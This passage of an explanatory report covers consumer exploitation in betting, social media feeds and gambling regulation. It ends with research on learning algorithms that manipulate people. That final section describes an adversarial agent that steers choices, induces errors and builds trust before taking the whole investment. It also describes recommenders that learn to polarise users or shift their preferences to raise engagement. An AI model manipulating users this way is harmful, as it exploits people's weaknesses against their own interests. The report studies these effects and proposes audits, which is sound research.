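| Sportsbooks in New Jersey and Maryland | Official filings | None | 19–21 cents |

The 35-cent loss is high largely because of one football match, on which buyers lost 86 cents of every dollar. The 16.6-cent loss is more typical, but it excludes fees. Quantcha's *Of Course Parlay Traders Are Getting Destroyed*, a software vendor's blog post, puts the fee at 6.3% of the stake on a 10-cent contract, the median price in its sample of parlays. Adding this fee would bring the buyers' loss to about 23 cents, slightly more than sportsbooks keep. Thirteen days is too short a period to conclude that Kalshi is more expensive for buyers than sportsbooks, but there is no good evidence that it is much cheaper.

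Competition seems to work better on simple parlays than on long ones. Moshrefi compared the prices of 12,639 Kalshi parlays, each combining different games, with the prices of their separate legs. Parlays with two to four legs typically cost almost exactly what the legs implied, while the typical ten-leg parlay cost 22% more than its legs implied. Moshrefi found that parlays priced at 30 cents won only about 24% of the time. Most parlays at that price probably have few legs, so a markup over the legs can't easily explain the shortfall. The shortfall may partly be bad luck, since the sample covers only 15 days and popular parlays tend to share the same teams.

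Having several firms quote prices did not guarantee a good price either. In a sample described in *ParlayMarket* (2026), each parlay received 4.5 quotes on average, but even the best quote left a gap of about 12 cents between the buying and selling prices. Some quotes were also inconsistent with the fact that two outcomes can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone. One priced a pair of outcomes at 80 cents when one of the two cost 14 cents by itself.

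A lower margin can also coincide with larger losses. Analysts at Citizens, an investment bank, used data from a bet-tracking app and found that parlay bettors lost 18% of their bankroll on prediction markets and 12% at sportsbooks. O'Boyle reports that larger stakes appear to explain the difference, since the average parlay was $66 on prediction markets and $34 at sportsbooks. Kalshi called the analysis "misleading and inaccurate", and the app's users may well be unusual. But Kalshi has started promoting parlays the way sportsbooks do. Sports Illustrated describes an 18-leg parlay that Kalshi suggested for a basketball game, with a possible return of $185 on $1. A few thousand people lost a total of $48,000 on it.

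### Why an honest rival may win nobody

Kalshi competes for people who want parlays and has little reason to discourage them from buying one. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed that even a firm that hides nothing from its own customers may not benefit from warning its rivals' customers about what the rivals hide.

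Suppose a hotel room costs 100 to provide and, for simplicity, that extras such as the minibar cost the hotel nothing. Half the guests are naive. They don't think about the extras when they book, and each ends up spending 20 on them. The extras therefore bring in an average of 10 per guest, and competition pushes the room price down to 90, where hotels just break even. Naive guests pay 110 in total. Informed guests pay only the 90, but they go to some trouble to avoid the extras, such as bringing their own drinks. If they would pay 5 to be spared that trouble, their stay effectively costs them 95.

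A rival now opens with no extras and a price of 100, and advertises what the other hotels are doing. Naive guests who understand the advertisement become informed guests. They could pay 100 at the honest hotel, but they go back to the old one with their own drinks because that way they pay only 95. The honest hotel has paid to educate them and gained no new customers.

Whether an honest hotel charging 100 could win informed guests depends on how many guests are naive and how hard the extras are to avoid. If a share n of guests is naive, the old hotel's room costs 100 − 20n, and an informed guest pays 105 − 20n in total, including 5 to avoid the extras. The honest hotel would then be cheaper for informed guests only if n were less than a quarter. It could also win them at a higher n if the extras were harder to avoid. If half the guests were naive and avoiding the extras cost 15, informed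 guests would pay 105 at the old hotel and would prefer the honest one.

In this model, hotels earn no more than they would without the trick, because competition eliminates the extra profit from naive guests. Low profits are therefore no evidence that an industry treats its customers well. The model leaves out learning, though guests who travel often will presumably notice the minibar bill. It also fits betting imperfectly. Skilled bettors could benefit from generous odds and bonuses funded by parlay buyers, as informed guests benefit from what naive guests pay, but bookmakers restrict skilled bettors and so keep more of the money.

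### Leaving a platform together

A calmer social media feed faces a different obstacle: people want to be where their friends are. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. If other students stayed, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. By the usual reasoning, the apps are worth at least that much to them.

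The researchers then asked users about a deactivation that covered both them and the other participating students at their university. Users would now pay $28 on average for everyone to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Apparently, they stayed on the apps in large part because they didn't want to be the only one missing.

Poor self-control doesn't easily explain this, because someone who wanted help resisting TikTok would value deactivating their own account even if nobody else left. People with no bias could end up in the same trap, so it isn't strictly an exploit. But it protects exploits, because users who dislike what a feed does to them will still stay if other people are there. A rival has to attract whole groups of friends at once, and people who wish nobody used TikTok may not want another app like it. The participants were all students, who may find an app unusually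 hard to avoid, and some may have been paying to stop a habit they disapproved of in other people.

Advertisers provide most of the money, so they could in principle demand something better. In July 2020, more than a thousand companies paused their advertising on Facebook in a campaign against hate speech. Facebook's revenue for that quarter was still 22% higher than a year earlier, because millions of small advertisers stayed. Twitter was more vulnerable. Elon Musk, who bought it in October 2022, said the following July that its advertising revenue had fallen by about half.

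Advertisers can hurt a platform, but mainly over material that embarrasses them. They have no similar reason to object when someone scrolls for an hour longer than planned, because that hour gives them more chances to show advertisements. Judging by the experiment by Guess and colleagues, a platform that switched to a chronological feed would lose some of those chances.

Paid subscriptions weaken this incentive. A company that charges $10 a month earns no more when a subscriber stays up until two in the morning. But it needs subscribers to renew, so if heavy users cancel less often, it still benefits from heavy use. Subscriptions can also exploit a different error. The gym members that DellaVigna and Malmendier studied paid a flat fee for visits they never made, and a social media company could also profit from people who forget to cancel. Paying to remove advertisements doesn't change which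 other posts people see unless the company changes how it ranks them.

Competition has helped most with simple bets placed before a match, where people can compare prices, switch bookmakers without waiting for their friends, and bet large sums when a price is wrong. It has done much less for people who buy ten-leg parlays, whose fair price is hard to work out, or who stay on an app because everyone else does. When customers like the exploit itself, as some people like a chatbot that flatters them, competing for their approval may make it more common.

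## How far did laws and lawsuits limit these practices?

Governments have tried to limit these practices where competition did not. Gambling regulators have changed how games look and sound, capped stakes and, in Norway, removed slot machines altogether. Social media companies have mostly faced lawsuits and investigations. The largest of these produced results only in 2026, so there is much better evidence on what the gambling rules achieved.

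### Changing how games look and sound

In the 1980s, the manufacturer Universal sold slot machines in Nevada that ran a second program each time the random number generator produced a loss. This program selected which losing symbols to show, and it favoured those that looked close to a jackpot. Rival manufacturers complained, and at the end of the decade Nevada's regulators banned the method. Under their rule, a machine that has selected a result may not make a further decision that changes what the player sees.

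The ban did not cover virtual reels, which can also produce extra near-misses but show exactly the result the machine drew. Harrigan and Dixon found such reels in Ontario twenty years later. Nobody seems to have measured whether people in Nevada gambled less after the ban. There is little reason to expect that they did, since manufacturers could produce much the same display by other means.

Nevada requires video poker machines to deal cards with the odds of a real deck, so a player who knows cards can work out the chances. The state could have made a similar rule for slot machine reels, but it never did.

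Britain's Gambling Commission introduced broader rules for online slots in October 2021. Each spin must last at least 2.5 seconds, and players must start each one themselves. The game must also show how long they have played and how much they have won or lost in the session. It may not use sounds or images to celebrate a result that returns no more than the stake, which rules out losses disguised as wins. Including images in the ban was probably important, since silence alone did little to correct players' beliefs in Dixon and colleagues' experiment.

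The Commission later assessed these rules and concluded that people played less intensively and did not raise their stakes to make up for the slower pace. But the rules took effect together, so the assessment can't show which of them mattered. People were also changing their habits as pandemic restrictions ended. In January 2025, the Commission extended the ban on autoplay to other online casino games and set a minimum of five seconds per game.

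### Capping the stakes

Britain's betting shops have terminals that offer roulette and other casino games. Until 2019, customers could stake up to £100 on each 20-second spin. The government first tried a mild restriction in April 2015, requiring customers to log in to an account or ask the staff before staking more than £50. The government's evaluation found that many customers bet slightly less than £50 instead, and that some played for longer.

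In April 2019, the government cut the maximum stake to £2. Online slots had no legal limit until 2025, when the government set a maximum stake of £5 in April and £2 for people aged 18 to 24 in May. The table shows the most someone could stake in an hour at the fastest permitted pace, and the average loss on that amount. It uses the true hold of 2.7% for single-zero roulette and an assumed 5% for slots.

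| Game | Maximum stake | Shortest game | Most staked in an hour | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting shop roulette before April 2019 | £100 | 20 seconds | £18,000 | £486 |
| Betting shop roulette since April 2019 | £2 | 20 seconds | £360 | £10 |
| Slots on the same terminals | £2 | 2.5 seconds | £2,880 | £144 |
| Online slots, ages 18 to 24 | £2 | 2.5 seconds | £2,880 | £144 |
| Online slots, ages 25 and over | £5 | 2.5 seconds | £7,200 | £360 |

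Hardly anyone plays at the maximum for a full hour, but these limits protect the people who lose control. The 2019 cut reduced the most a player could lose on roulette by 98%. Betting shops' revenue from roulette fell sharply, and William Hill announced it would close about 700 shops.

Some play moved to slots on the same terminals, which already had the £2 limit but ran eight times faster. Betfred and Paddy Power also introduced roulette-like games that took much larger bets, which they did not count as machine games. They withdrew these games after the Gambling Commission intervened. It is harder to say how much play moved online, because online gambling was already growing and the pandemic closed the shops a year later. The stake cut clearly ended very large losses on one product, but the evidence that it reduced gambling problems overall is weaker.

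The online limits allow much larger losses. Someone aged 25 or over can still lose about three-quarters as much per hour as on the old roulette terminals. Most online spins cost far less than £5 anyway. The limits have evidently not shrunk the business, since the Gambling Commission reported higher revenue from online slots in April to June 2025 than a year earlier. Revenue might have grown faster without the limits, though, and a cap that affects only the largest bets could still help the people who make them.

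### Removing the machines

Norway went furthest. In the early 2000s, private operators ran slot machines in shops, petrol stations and kiosks across the country. The government stopped the machines from accepting banknotes in July 2006 and removed the machines a year later. The state gambling company then replaced them with fewer machines that require a personal card and stop players who reach a daily or monthly loss limit.

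In *Limited Cash Flow on Slot Machines* (2010), Hansen and Rossow used school surveys to study a ban on banknotes in slot machines. They found that teenagers' gambling on the machines fell by about a fifth. Players could still use coins, but had to stop and find change when they ran out, which gave them a moment to reconsider.

Ingeborg Lund (2009) studied the removal of electronic gaming machines (EGMs) in *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers when EGMs are Banned*. She compared surveys from before and after and found that people who had used the machines gambled less and had fewer problems, with little sign that they had switched to other games. Rossow and Hansen (2016) later reviewed Norwegian policy and also concluded that spending and problem gambling fell after the restrictions.

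This is the best evidence that a gambling law worked, but the surveys rely on people's own reports of their gambling, and the whole country changed at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. The timing also helped, because in 2007 someone who missed the machine at the petrol station had to go home and turn on a computer to find another. Today they could open a foreign casino on their phone while still at the petrol station, so a government that tried this now would also have to deal with online gambling.

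### The social media verdicts

Social media has no equivalent of a maximum stake, so American plaintiffs have instead argued that the apps are negligently designed. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, who said she had become addicted as a child. NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that her lawyers pointed to features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

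The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and both companies appealed in July. Meta's share was $4.2 million, which it took in about every eleven minutes in 2025. But KGM's trial was the first of more than 20 test cases, and thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. Three thousand awards of $6 million would total $18 billion, so a company that could easily afford this verdict could still reasonably worry about it.

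A jury in New Mexico also found against Meta in 2026. The state had sued mainly over the sexual exploitation of children on the company's platforms, so the case has less bearing on whether feeds exploit poor self-control.

The largest case ended in August 2026, a week into a trial in Oakland, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the main changes Meta agreed to make for children on Instagram and Facebook. Meta will put a "hard cap" on daily use, add pauses, stop push notifications during school hours on weekdays and limit features such as "like" counts that encourage children to compare themselves with others. It will also check ages more thoroughly and give parents better controls.

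The money is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue, a large penalty but one the company can absorb. The hard cap may matter more because, like Norway's loss limit, it stops teenagers who would dismiss a reminder and keep scrolling. How well it works will depend on how many hours it allows and whether Meta can tell that a user is 14. The terms that Ortutay lists do not require Meta to stop ranking posts by engagement, and they do little for adults, though Allcott and colleagues found self-control problems among adults too.

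According to another version of the Associated Press story (2026), the deal ties Meta's reforms to similar action by TikTok and YouTube. This condition makes sense because if Instagram cuts teenagers off after an hour and TikTok does not, many will spend the second hour on TikTok, and Meta will have lost users without helping them much. The condition could lead the whole industry to make similar reforms, or it could give each company an excuse to wait for the others. The deal is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on how long teenagers use the apps.

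### Is it addiction?

Meta responded to the Los Angeles verdict by saying that teenagers' mental health is complex and cannot be linked to a single app. Many researchers share some of that doubt. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research and found that it did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. Psychiatry's main diagnostic manuals recognise gambling disorder but not social media addiction.

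People may also be too quick to call themselves addicts. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), Anderson and Wood surveyed American Instagram users and found that 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only about 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Most heavy use looked more like habit. Encouraging people to see their use as an addiction made them feel less in control of it, so warnings about addictive apps could also do some harm.

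Experiments suggest that social media makes people a little less happy. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and the users' wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. An experiment on individuals could miss harms that affect a whole group, such as feeling left out of other people's parties. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) addressed this by comparing American colleges that received Facebook earlier with those that received it later. Students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived, by a similarly small amount. That version of Facebook had no ranked feed like today's, autoplay or short videos, so the result may not apply to current apps and is not evidence against those features.

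A design can seriously harm a few people even if its average effect is small. A jury in a negligence case must decide whether the design harmed the plaintiff, so it could be right about KGM even if most teenagers are fine. But nobody can observe how KGM would have fared without Instagram, so the jury could also be wrong.

The dispute over addiction matters less for whether feeds exploit people, since a company can profit when people scroll for longer than they meant to, even if they have no diagnosable disorder. Both sides may have made the argument harder than necessary by fighting over the medical word. Addiction matters more in court, because plaintiffs have to show an injury and a wasted evening is a minor one.

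### Free speech and defective feeds

The other main objection to the lawsuits is legal. Choosing which posts to show, and in what order, resembles a newspaper editor's work, and critics say courts should not treat an editor's choices as a product defect. Section 230, a 1996 law, also protects American websites from most liability for what their users post. The critics argue that if videos about dieting harm a girl, her complaint is really about the videos, and that an endless feed of dull posts would not have hooked her.

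Plaintiffs reply that they object to how the products are designed, not to any message. Autoplay starts the next video, and a 2 a.m. notification wakes a child, regardless of the content. This argument is strong for autoplay and notifications but weaker for ranking, because a ranking formula only chooses between posts.

American courts have not settled whether feeds ranked only by user behavior are protected expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of posts according to its own standards as protected expression, but it expressly left open the case of feeds that respond only to how users behave and apply no content standards. A feed ranked purely by predicted clicks and replies would come close to that description. Few real feeds fit it exactly, because platforms also remove or demote some posts under their own rules.

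In related lawsuits in 2023, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in the states' case against Meta, let plaintiffs pursue claims about poor parental controls and poor tools for limiting one's own use. But she held that Section 230 blocked claims that the companies should have limited the length of sessions by default or prevented use during school hours. Meta has now agreed in a settlement to a daily cap and to silence notifications during school hours. A settlement can include measures that a court might not have been able to order, but it leaves the legal question unanswered, so the next company to face such a claim can fight it from the beginning.

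### Europe's approach

The European Union can act against a platform without finding an injured user. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take effective measures against them. Platforms that breach the Act can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Act through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations.

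The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) argues that TikTok's assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use that a company can easily measure, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also thought that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss, and that its parental controls took parents time and skill to use. It wants TikTok to change the app's basic design, for instance by phasing out infinite scroll and adding effective breaks.

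TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for up to $186 billion in annual revenue, which would make the largest possible fine about $11 billion.

In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission thinks Meta should switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". The article describes the legal basis as contestable and the announcement as largely strategic and symbolic. A third finding, in November, concerns TikTok's practice of recommending more of what a user has watched, which can lead to long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image (Isola,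 *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026).

These findings are preliminary, and the companies can still contest them. A platform could also nominally comply by writing a more thorough risk assessment and changing little else, so the Commission's demand for different defaults is the one most likely to affect users, if it survives.

The Commission has meanwhile proposed to regulate such designs more directly. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that two recent proposals, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would cover shops and games as well as social media. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, lists its main provisions:

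- Services must let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use, if the company designed them to do so or could reasonably have foreseen it.
- Games may not sell loot boxes, which are paid prizes with unknown contents, to anyone under 18. They must tell adults the odds and let them disable the boxes.
- Free trials may not turn into paid subscriptions unless the customer actively accepts, and customers must be able to cancel online in a few clicks.

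The words "reasonably foreseen" matter because a company that finds a profitable design by A/B testing may never have intended to exploit anyone. Under this wording, it could not excuse itself by saying that it only chose the design that performed best. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal also treats a decision to continue using a service as a transaction. Consumer law could then protect someone who loses an evening to a service as well as someone who loses money.

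The proposal addresses Calo's worry about firms that target individual weaknesses less fully. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities in general, but according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the corresponding article covers only minors and sensitive personal data. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal, which would apply only a year after becoming law.

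*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google and TikTok opposed the idea in the public consultation, arguing that existing EU law already dealt with these harms. TikTok then rejected the Commission's attempt to use existing law against it. A company can consistently believe that the law is adequate and that it has complied, but together those positions leave little for a regulator to do.

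Campaigners think the proposal is too weak. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) of the campaign group European Digital Rights welcomes many of the new bans but complains that the proposal still leaves too much work to users. The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in losses to consumers, including the value of their time. That estimate presumably depends heavily on how many people would use the off switch.

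Few DraftKings users in Massachusetts set themselves a limit, whereas most people used the limiting tool that Allcott and colleagues offered them. But those people had joined a study about phone use, and the researchers gave them the tool directly. If users have to go through four menus to find the switch, low use like that at DraftKings seems more likely. The Commission asked Meta to turn autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, which is a stronger demand than the one in its own proposal for adults.

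### Why some measures worked better

The best-supported rules did not depend on gamblers recognising their own mistakes. Norway's ban on banknotes slowed down everyone who used a machine, including people who would never have set themselves a limit. Britain's £2 maximum stake protected even gamblers who believed the next spin would win.

Rules also helped when they limited how much people could lose rather than the trick that kept them playing. When Nevada banned one way of producing near-misses, designers had another, but no arrangement of symbols can make a player lose £100 on a £2 stake. Regulators can also limit losses without proving which psychological effect is at work, which is useful because the research on near-misses is still uncertain. The nearest equivalent for a social media feed is a cap on time, which is cruder because it counts an hour of messages from friends the same as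 an hour of arguments with strangers.

Even strict rules worked less well when people had a close substitute. Norway removed every slot machine and saw little switching to other gambling, while Britain restricted roulette but left much faster slots on the same screen. A social media rule that covers only one company has the same problem as Britain's, because users can switch to a competitor, so the condition in Meta's settlement could turn out to be important.

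These measures also took a pleasure away from people without a gambling problem, such as Norwegians who enjoyed putting a few coins in a machine after shopping. Stake limits affect such people much less, because someone who bets 50 pence a spin won't notice a £2 cap.

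## Can a learning algorithm find human weaknesses without being told of them?

Bans on near-misses and autoplay address tricks that people designed. An algorithm that searches for whatever raises its score might find similar tricks without anyone designing them and without any knowledge of psychology. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built such an algorithm and tested it on 660 people in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

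### Practising on an imitation person

Algorithms that learn by trial and error need far more trials than people will sit through, so Dezfouli and colleagues worked in three steps. They first took records of people doing a simple task under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from what had happened so far. A second algorithm, called the adversary, then trained against this network for hundreds of thousands of steps. It controlled some part of the task, such as when rewards appeared, and scored points when the network did what the researchers wanted. Finally, real people did the task with the adversary in control.

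The adversary could learn about human weakness only from the imitation, because nobody gave it a list of biases. The imitation was very simple. The *Supplementary Information* by Dezfouli and colleagues lists networks with only three to ten units in the layer that tracks a person's history.

In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times. After each choice they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary set which squares would pay before each choice, and it was meant to get people to prefer one square, the target. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square in total, so it could not simply pay people for choosing the target.

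The imitation was trained on the choices of 484 people, published in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). Dezfouli and colleagues then tried the adversary on 157 other people, who chose the target 70% of the time. Because both squares held the same number of rewards, they compared this with an even split rather than with a control group who received rewards at random times. If the target was usually on one side, a habit of clicking on that side could explain part of the 20-percentage-point gap, but it would have to be a strong habit to explain all of it.

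In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target again and again. Once the imitation had settled on the target, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to rounds when the imitation was unlikely to choose that square, which used them up without the imitation seeing them. Meanwhile, it rewarded the target only occasionally, which kept the imitation choosing it and saved rewards for later. If the imitation started choosing the other square, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a few rounds. The occasional rewards resemble the unpredictable rewards of a slot machine, but the algorithm found this pattern from the imitation's behaviour alone.

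The steering didn't necessarily cost anyone money. A person who always chose the target would collect 25 smiley faces, and a person who chose at random would average 25 too. The task is therefore clearer evidence that the algorithm can influence people than that it can exploit them.

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. That adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the model imitating people to choose it only 58% of the time. The adversary trained against the imitation model got Q-learning to choose the target only 55% of the time. So each adversary had found weaknesses particular to the learner it trained against.

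### Causing errors and winning trust

The second task tested self-restraint. People pressed the space bar whenever a common shape appeared and had to hold back for a rare one, which made up 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared and received no information about the person playing. It had trained against an imitation of human players, built from the responses of 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. The 139 people who saw the adversary's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people made more mistakes, but still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have made people more alert.

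The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could give any number of them to the adversary. The researchers tripled the amount given, and the adversary returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. They trained the imitation on 232 people who had received random repayments. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, then played against 209 people and earned significantly more than the random repayments had.

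The adversary started with high repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invests all 20 units, the pot is 60. When the adversary returns 75% of that, it keeps only 15, but the person gets 45 and so has good reason to invest again. If it returns nothing, it keeps all 60. Swindlers have long used this strategy, and of the three tasks, this one comes closest to an exploit. People who knew the plan would at least have kept their money in the last round.

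Dezfouli and colleagues also used the same procedure for a better goal, training another adversary to make the two sides' total earnings as equal as possible. In games with 155 people, it left a smaller gap than either the random repayments or the profit-seeking adversary.

In all three tasks, the researchers gave the adversary favourable conditions. It had at most five possible moves, the rules never changed, and it could practise for as long as it needed. In the choice task, it also controlled every reward. A betting app has the records to build an imitation of its customers, but it doesn't control who wins the match, and its customers can close the app or ask a friend for advice. An imitation also becomes unreliable in situations that the recorded people never faced, and an adversary may push it into those situations.

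### Later work on steering

A psychologist might have done just as well in the choice task without any search. Dan and Loewenstein had set up a contest to test whether mathematical models of choice or general psychological principles produce better reward schedules for biasing people's choices. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), which they wrote with Ori Plonsky, reports the results. Technion UK (2025), which is linked to Plonsky's university, summarises them as showing that the models can be more effective than intuition. But people wrote those models, so the results support calculation over rules of thumb without showing that a search can succeed unaided by human ideas.

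In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied how steering affects people's decisions in the choice and self-restraint tasks. They used networks with only four hidden units, so they could work out where a person's tendencies would settle if the same event kept recurring. When one option kept paying nothing, the settling point for that option was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under an adversary. If these figures are the log-odds of choosing that option, the chance of choosing it rose from 44% to 75%. People would then keep choosing an option even while it paid nothing, which fits the occasional payments in the earlier experiment.

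Two published abstracts of this work by George and colleagues differ on how much the adversary changes a person's decisions. One describes an adversary that reshapes the whole pattern of decisions, while the other reports changes only in particular parts of it, with no detectable shift in responses after a reward. The narrower description seems better supported, though failing to detect a shift doesn't prove there was none.

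George and colleagues propose an audit based on these settling points. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's records and flag anyone who had drifted outside the range found in ordinary behaviour. They also report that people's starting points predict who is susceptible, with a correlation of −0.60. If they measured susceptibility as the change from the starting point, some of that correlation would appear by chance, because people who happen to measure low the first time tend to measure higher the second. On a real platform, the auditor would struggle to establish the ordinary range, because most available records come from people whose feeds were already ranked by an algorithm.

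People may be harder to steer when they know they have an opponent. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, had people play rock-paper-scissors against computers. Earlier research had found that players tend to repeat a move that won and drop one that lost, which an opponent could exploit. But against computers that no strategy could beat, these participants played almost at random, which made their moves hard to predict. When a computer had a weakness, they learned to exploit it, even if that meant going against the habit. People choosing between two squares or scrolling through a feed see no opponent to be wary of.

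### Do recommendation systems learn to change people?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made a much larger claim about social media. In his book *Human Compatible*, he argues that an algorithm rewarded for clicks does best by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" (quoted in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum). He says that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm learns to make people more extreme, and that the consequences include a resurgence of fascism. In a 2022 interview with the World Economic Forum, he added that hundreds of nudges a day can move someone's opinions a long way.

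An algorithm that always picks the post most likely to get a click now won't give up clicks to change how users behave later. Reinforcement learning can instead aim for the most clicks over a long series of posts, and giving up some clicks early may then raise the total. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a case where it does in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Their recommender showed simulated users 30 political posts in a row. One of these users clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, but each right-wing post made the user more likely to click on left-wing posts afterwards, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this effect on evidence that seeing opposing views can harden people's own.

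Thirty left-wing posts at the starting rate would earn 12 clicks. Suppose eight right-wing posts were enough to reach the limit. They would earn 0.8 clicks, but the remaining 22 posts, all left-wing, would earn 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

A recommender trained by Q-learning learned to polarise simulated users. It spent roughly the first quarter of each series of posts finding out which way a user leaned, and the second quarter mostly showing posts from the other side. In the second half, it showed the now more partisan user what they wanted. It could not polarise centrists, and showed them what they already liked.

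However, a crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first ten posts and then sticking with whatever had worked best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a less manipulative one earned about as much. The result also suggests that a company could give up the manipulation without losing much reward, at least in this simulation.

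Designing an algorithm to consider only immediate reward may not prevent the problem. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), algorithms played a game against their own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but reduced the next round's reward by one point. An algorithm that considers only the current round should defect, and a standard one did. The researchers also tried population-based training, which runs many copies of an algorithm and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the copies often learned to cooperate, partly because those that had cooperated earlier were earning more when the replacements were made. Competition can select gym contracts in the same way, even if no owner plans ahead.

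Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a toy news site, where each article raised users' interest in its topic and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The researchers had built the site so that its users would change under any recommender, but with population-based training, users' interests changed faster and further, and the recommender became accurate sooner. Most runs ended with only one type of user left, so the recommender could also improve its accuracy by driving people away.

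A social media company does something comparable if it tests several ranking formulas for weeks and keeps the one that raises use. Each formula may be based only on immediate reactions, as X's published one mostly is, but the company is still selecting for whatever brings people back later. A company can run far fewer such tests than a simulation can, so it would be more likely to find a simple effect by chance than a strategy with three phases.

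*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2022) came closest to simulating Russell's argument. The simulated users adjusted their tastes to what they expected to see, and users with certain tastes were more predictable. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning drew most users toward one of these predictable tastes. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The table shows how users' choices scored by their tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

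| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only engagement, the first score, would choose the second recommender, even though its users, by their original preferences, would have seen no value in what it led them to choose. The third recommender avoids most of this problem, but its engagement is almost 30% lower than the second's. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it would matter to a company paid by the click.

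All these simulations assume that recommendations change people in ways an algorithm can profit from. Given that assumption, learning algorithms can find the effect and use it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting where a recommender would act on the incentive, and that some real settings will differ.

### What is known about real platforms

There is much less evidence from real platforms. Companies do use the relevant kind of algorithm. Writing in 2022, Carroll and colleagues cited work by YouTube and Meta on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, but said that nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation occurs in practice.

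The experiments on real feeds did not test Russell's claim either. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching to X's ranked feed shifted some users' political views, so ranking can change people. But this doesn't show that the algorithm had learned to change users because doing so made them easier to predict. It may have promoted activists' posts only because those posts got reactions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits its influence over users if it makes some recommendation that it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. Nobody can observe that world, but a company could train one recommender on immediate clicks and another on months of engagement. If the second kept showing people posts they disliked and then earned more from those people later, that would be good evidence for Russell's claim.

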